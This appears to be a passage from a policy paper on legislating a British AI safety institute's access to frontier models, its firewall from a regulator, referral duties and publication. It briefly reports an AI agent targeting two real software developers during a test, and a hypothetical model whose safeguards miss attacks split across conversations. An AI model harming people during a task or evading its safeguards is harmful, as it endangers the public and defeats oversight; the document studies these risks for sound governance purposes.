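An institute that can demand a model's weights becomes a target for anyone who wants to steal them. The 2026 RUSI framework by Hurel and colleagues lists seven risks of giving outside evaluators access:

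- theft of the model
- reconstruction of the model from knowledge of how its developer built it
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that stays open after the work ends

Any of these can lead to somebody using the model to cause harm, which the framework treats as an outcome.

The framework then rates each kind of access against each risk. A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access.

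| Kind of access | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | Bypassing safeguards |
| Reading weights and other internals | Theft; accidental exposure |
| Changing weights and other internals | Tampering; bypassing safeguards; harmful use; access that stays open |
| Seeing evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Using the developer's computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access that stays open |

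Even black-box access is rated a medium theft risk, because an adversary can train a copy of the model on its answers. The ratings are indicative, based on research, public incidents and consultations with experts. They still suggest that a statute should let the institute read the weights only when queries cannot answer its question, and change them only when reading them is not enough.

The proposed controls against theft include isolated hardware, systems that block exports, logs of each session and staff vetting. Credentials should expire automatically so that access does not stay open. The weights never need to leave the developer's computers.

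The framework is meant for private evaluators, so parts of it would fit a government institute badly. A developer that reviewed the session logs could learn the institute's tests and train its model to pass them. The institute could keep the logs itself and show them to the developer only if there were signs of a leak. Research by NIST and OpenMined on evaluations that keep both models and tests confidential might eventually remove this conflict.

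Hurel and colleagues propose assessing an evaluator's security before it gets access. A developer could use such an assessment to delay access, so the National Cyber Security Centre could certify a British institute once a year instead.

The framework focuses on malicious people and human error, and mostly leaves out misbehaviour by the model itself. Yet such misbehaviour caused AISI's most serious known accident, in which a Mythos 5 agent targeted two real software developers during a test. An institute with a legal right to test dangerous models should also have a legal duty to contain them, and someone outside the institute should check that it does.

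### Who enforces a refusal

A judge is the most independent enforcer of access but often the slowest. NIOSH waited months for its Inland Steel warrant, and an AI developer can release several models in that time. A minister could act the same day, but might give way to a company that threatened to invest elsewhere. If the regulator enforced access, engineers might come to see the institute's scientists as working for the regulator.

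The law could secure the institute's access mainly by barring developers from releasing a covered model until the institute certifies that it has received what it asked for. The certificate would cover only delivery, not the test results. The testing period would then last 20 business days and end whether or not the institute had finished, so a slow institute could not block a model indefinitely.

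A developer that considered a demand excessive could challenge it before a specialist judge, who would have to rule within five working days. The judge could also fine a developer in proportion to its turnover if it kept refusing to comply. Fines would matter most after an incident, when there may be no launch to delay.

But this might not matter to a developer with no customers in the country. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that most leading models come from companies outside Britain's jurisdiction. The Australian committee suggested that developers training models abroad could meet its requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten countries besides Britain.

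If institutes accepted each other's tests, a developer could deliver its model just once, perhaps to the institute in its own country. Other governments would then have to trust results they had not produced, which would be hard now because CAISI has stopped publishing its reports. RUSI also warns that a narrow group increasingly sets the terms of access to frontier models on national-security grounds, and that outsiders cannot see some of those terms.

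An institute can download and test open-weight models, including many from China, without permission, but usually only after release, when it may be impossible to recall every copy. An access law would therefore have most effect on foreign developers that want to sell a closed model in the country, and little effect on other foreign developers.

### What the firewall covers

A single rule protecting all the information the institute holds would be either too strict or too weak. Protection should depend on how the institute got the information and what the regulator wants to do with it.

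| Information | May the regulator use it to delay a release? | May the regulator use it to impose a penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the institute's own tests | Yes | Yes, after repeating the test |
| Documents the developer had to supply | Yes, after a referral | Only if the regulator obtains them itself |
| Information the developer or its staff volunteered | Yes, after a referral and without names | No, and it may not use leads from it either |
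| The developer's ordinary records | Yes | Yes, using the regulator's own powers |

The second row resembles the Australian committee's advice. Piper Alderman reports that the committee wants to stop regulators from imposing penalties based on certain information that companies must report. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties for what they found.

The first row responds to the objection that a firewall around an AI test result would achieve very little. An AI test can show directly that a model does something the rules forbid, and other people can repeat the test. The objection has less force in aviation, where an accident investigator's view of the probable cause is a judgment about the past.

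A test can still depend on something the institute learned in confidence. Suppose an engineer explains how to defeat a safety filter, and the institute then defeats it. That result comes partly from what she told them. The institute could deal with this by filing a dated test plan before it interviews anyone. The regulator could use the results of tests in that plan for any purpose. If a later test relied on volunteered information, the regulator could use its results only to prevent harm.

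The regulator should also have to prove that its evidence came from an independent source, as American prosecutors must after they compel testimony under immunity. Dated records of why it opened each case would help the regulator prove this, as would a rule that officials who read the institute's referrals may not work on penalties.

The law should protect the developer's drafts and copies of the information it gave the institute, to avoid a repeat of the *St. Regis* dispute. As in Australia, the regulator should still be able to demand the original records, such as the test logs behind a report.

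A safe harbour is an alternative to a strict firewall. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) describes regimes that reduce or waive penalties for companies that discover a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. A safe harbour lowers *F*, the penalty in the earlier inequality, while a firewall lowers *q*, the chance that information reaches an enforcer.

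In the first section's invented example, the benefit of disclosure was 2 and the penalty was 50. If the evaluator is also the enforcer, *q* is 1, so the penalty has to fall by more than 96%, to below 2, for the developer to disclose a flaw. Few governments would promise so large a cut for a serious flaw. With a leaky firewall and a *q* of 0.2, a cut of just over 80% would be enough. At a *q* of 0.02, the developer would disclose without any cut. A modest safe harbour therefore works better as a backup to a firewall than as a replacement for one.

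### When the institute must raise the alarm

The most serious objection to a firewall is that it could keep information about a danger from the people able to stop it. The institute should therefore have a duty to refer grave dangers, whereas HSSIB can choose whether to refer them. Ministers would define those dangers in advance, in line with the Commons committee's plan.

The institute's director would decide after hearing from two scientists who had not worked on the test, and would have to tell the regulator and the developer within 24 hours. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, SB 53 also gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent public threat, and 15 days to report other incidents.

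A director might also stay silent to keep a developer's goodwill. She should have to record her reasons whenever she rejects a referral her staff propose. Any member of the test team should be able to take the matter to an outside reviewer, who would also read all such decisions once a year.

A referral needs enough detail for the regulator to act on it. SB 53 requires developers to report the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether it involved internal use, according to the copy of the law on Counsel Stack. That may be enough to log an incident, but not to justify delaying a product. A referral should identify the model version, what it did, how often, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and include the developer's objections. It should leave out staff names, and include instructions for defeating the safeguards only if the regulator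 needs them to repeat the test.

California also shows that splitting reporting and enforcement between two offices does not by itself create a firewall. Developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, while the attorney general can seek penalties. But either office may share the reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

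The regulator should have to answer a referral in writing within three working days, as the 90 days allowed for answering the NTSB would be far too long. It also needs a power that works in practice. California's advisers want the state to be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and they want companies to have verified procedures for carrying one out.

### What the public learns

The institute should publish a summary of each evaluation when the model is released, or within a fixed period if the evaluation finishes later. Developers could correct factual errors and ask the institute to withhold dangerous details, but they could not veto publication. The director would decide what to withhold and state publicly what kind of material was left out.

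The institute should also list every refusal of access, every referral and the regulator's answer to it. A referral might have to stay secret until the developer has fixed the flaw. But after a set period, perhaps six months, the director should have to publish it or explain to a parliamentary committee why it is still secret.

### Keeping the two bodies apart

The Tony Blair Institute wants AISI to become an independent body at arm's length from ministers, but argues that making it a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. ControlAI wants AISI to be a regulator, and points out that the government has already promised to put it on a statutory footing. The government could keep that promise without making AISI a regulator, since HSSIB is a statutory body and does not regulate anyone.

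Independence depends on some ordinary administrative rules:

- **Appointments.** The director should serve a fixed term that outlasts a single government, and a parliamentary committee should approve the appointment.
- **Budget.** Funding should cover several years, and neither the regulator nor a department that promotes AI should control it. The institute should be able to tell Parliament directly if the money is too little, as the NTSB can tell Congress.
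- **Records.** The regulator's staff should have no access to the institute's computers, and each referral should leave a record of what the institute sent.
- **Staff.** Scientists who move to the regulator should not work on any developer they evaluated in the previous year. The law should ban them from *using* protected information as well as disclosing it, a gap in the English health law.

The restriction on staff is a drawback because there are so few experts, and two public bodies could end up competing to hire the same people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite offering lower salaries than private companies.

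The institute and the regulator need not duplicate everything. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that AISI's testing platform, Inspect, is open source, so a regulator could use the same software. The two bodies could also share computing facilities if they kept their data separate. The regulator would need enough scientists to repeat a disputed test, but not a second team to invent new ones. Most of its staff could be investigators, lawyers and auditors.

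### Where the regulator gets its evidence

If a regulator may not build penalty cases on most of what the institute knows, it needs good sources of its own. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California's law offers no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but a regulator that has to wait for a newspaper story is in a weak position.

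The regulator should be able to demand records, question executives and inspect a developer's safety procedures. It could require every developer above the threshold to file the same documents on the same dates. The regulator would then get much of what the institute sees, and because the demands would be routine, no one would have to ask whether a confidential tip had prompted them.

Independent auditors could provide more evidence. California has recently passed one law on organisations that verify AI systems and another creating a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The regulator should choose the auditor, or at least be able to reject the developer's choice.

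### One disputed model under three designs

Suppose a developer called Calder plans to release a model in ten days. The institute finds that the model broke into a closed copy of a hospital's network in 6 of 20 attempts with its safeguards off, and in none of 20 with them on. Calder says the second result proves that the product is safe. It also says the test network was weaker than a real one.

One of Calder's engineers has told the institute about an internal test that the company abandoned. The safeguards missed attacks that a user had split across several conversations.

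Calder's 20 safe attempts are weaker evidence than they sound. If the true success rate were 14%, 20 independent attempts would still all fail about 5% of the time. The institute would need about 300 attempts without a success to rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence. Even then, it would learn little about split attacks unless it tested them.

| | Voluntary agreement | Separated statute | Combined regulator |
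|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the test results | Calder, the institute and any officials it tells | Calder, the institute and, after a referral, the regulator | Calder and the regulator |
| Who knows about the abandoned test | Calder and the institute | Calder and the institute; the regulator learns of the flaw but not who revealed it | Perhaps only Calder |
| Who can delay the release | Calder | The regulator | The regulator |
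| What may support a later penalty | No statutory limit, but no regulator to impose one | Results from tests planned before the interview, once repeated, and evidence the regulator finds itself | Everything |

Under a voluntary agreement, the institute shows Calder its results and proposes a fix. In April 2026, Narayan told Parliament that AISI similarly assesses safeguards with companies and suggests mitigations. Calder might spend the ten days building a filter that tracks users across conversations, or it might decide that the test was unrealistic and release the model on time. The institute can warn ministers and hospitals, but only Calder can delay the launch.

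Under the separated statute, the institute notifies Calder and the regulator on the first day. Over the next three days, while Calder's engineers watch, it runs 300 more attempts with the safeguards on, splitting the attacks across conversations. Suppose 24 succeed, a rate of 8%. The regulator hears Calder's objections on the fifth day and postpones the release on the sixth. Calder can appeal to a judge.

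The regulator may use the 24 successes to postpone the release, but not to fine Calder, because the institute tried split attacks only after the engineer described them. If the institute's original test plan had included such attacks, the regulator could have repeated them and used the results for both purposes. The regulator may also fine Calder for hiding the abandoned test if that test was missing from records the company had to file anyway.

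This design has a weakness that no limited-use rule can remove, because a delay may cost Calder more than a fine. If a delay cost 20 in the units of the earlier example, Calder would volunteer the flaw only if the chance of a delay were below 10%, and the duty to refer grave dangers makes that chance much higher. The firewall will therefore encourage companies to disclose lesser flaws, but probably not a flaw that would stop a launch. To find those, the institute has to rely on its own tests and on individual engineers who are willing to talk.

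In a combined regulator, the evaluators can give their results to the enforcement team on the first day, and the regulator might postpone the release by the second day. If the tests had already revealed the split attacks, this would be the best of the three designs, because nobody would have to prepare a referral or wait for another body to answer it.

But the engineer now knows that anything she says could help the regulator fine her employer, and Calder's lawyers may insist on attending her interview. If she says nothing, the regulator has 6 successes with the safeguards off and none with them on, and Calder can argue that the product it intends to sell has never failed a test. The regulator could still demand all of Calder's internal test results, but it would have less than ten days to find the abandoned test among them.
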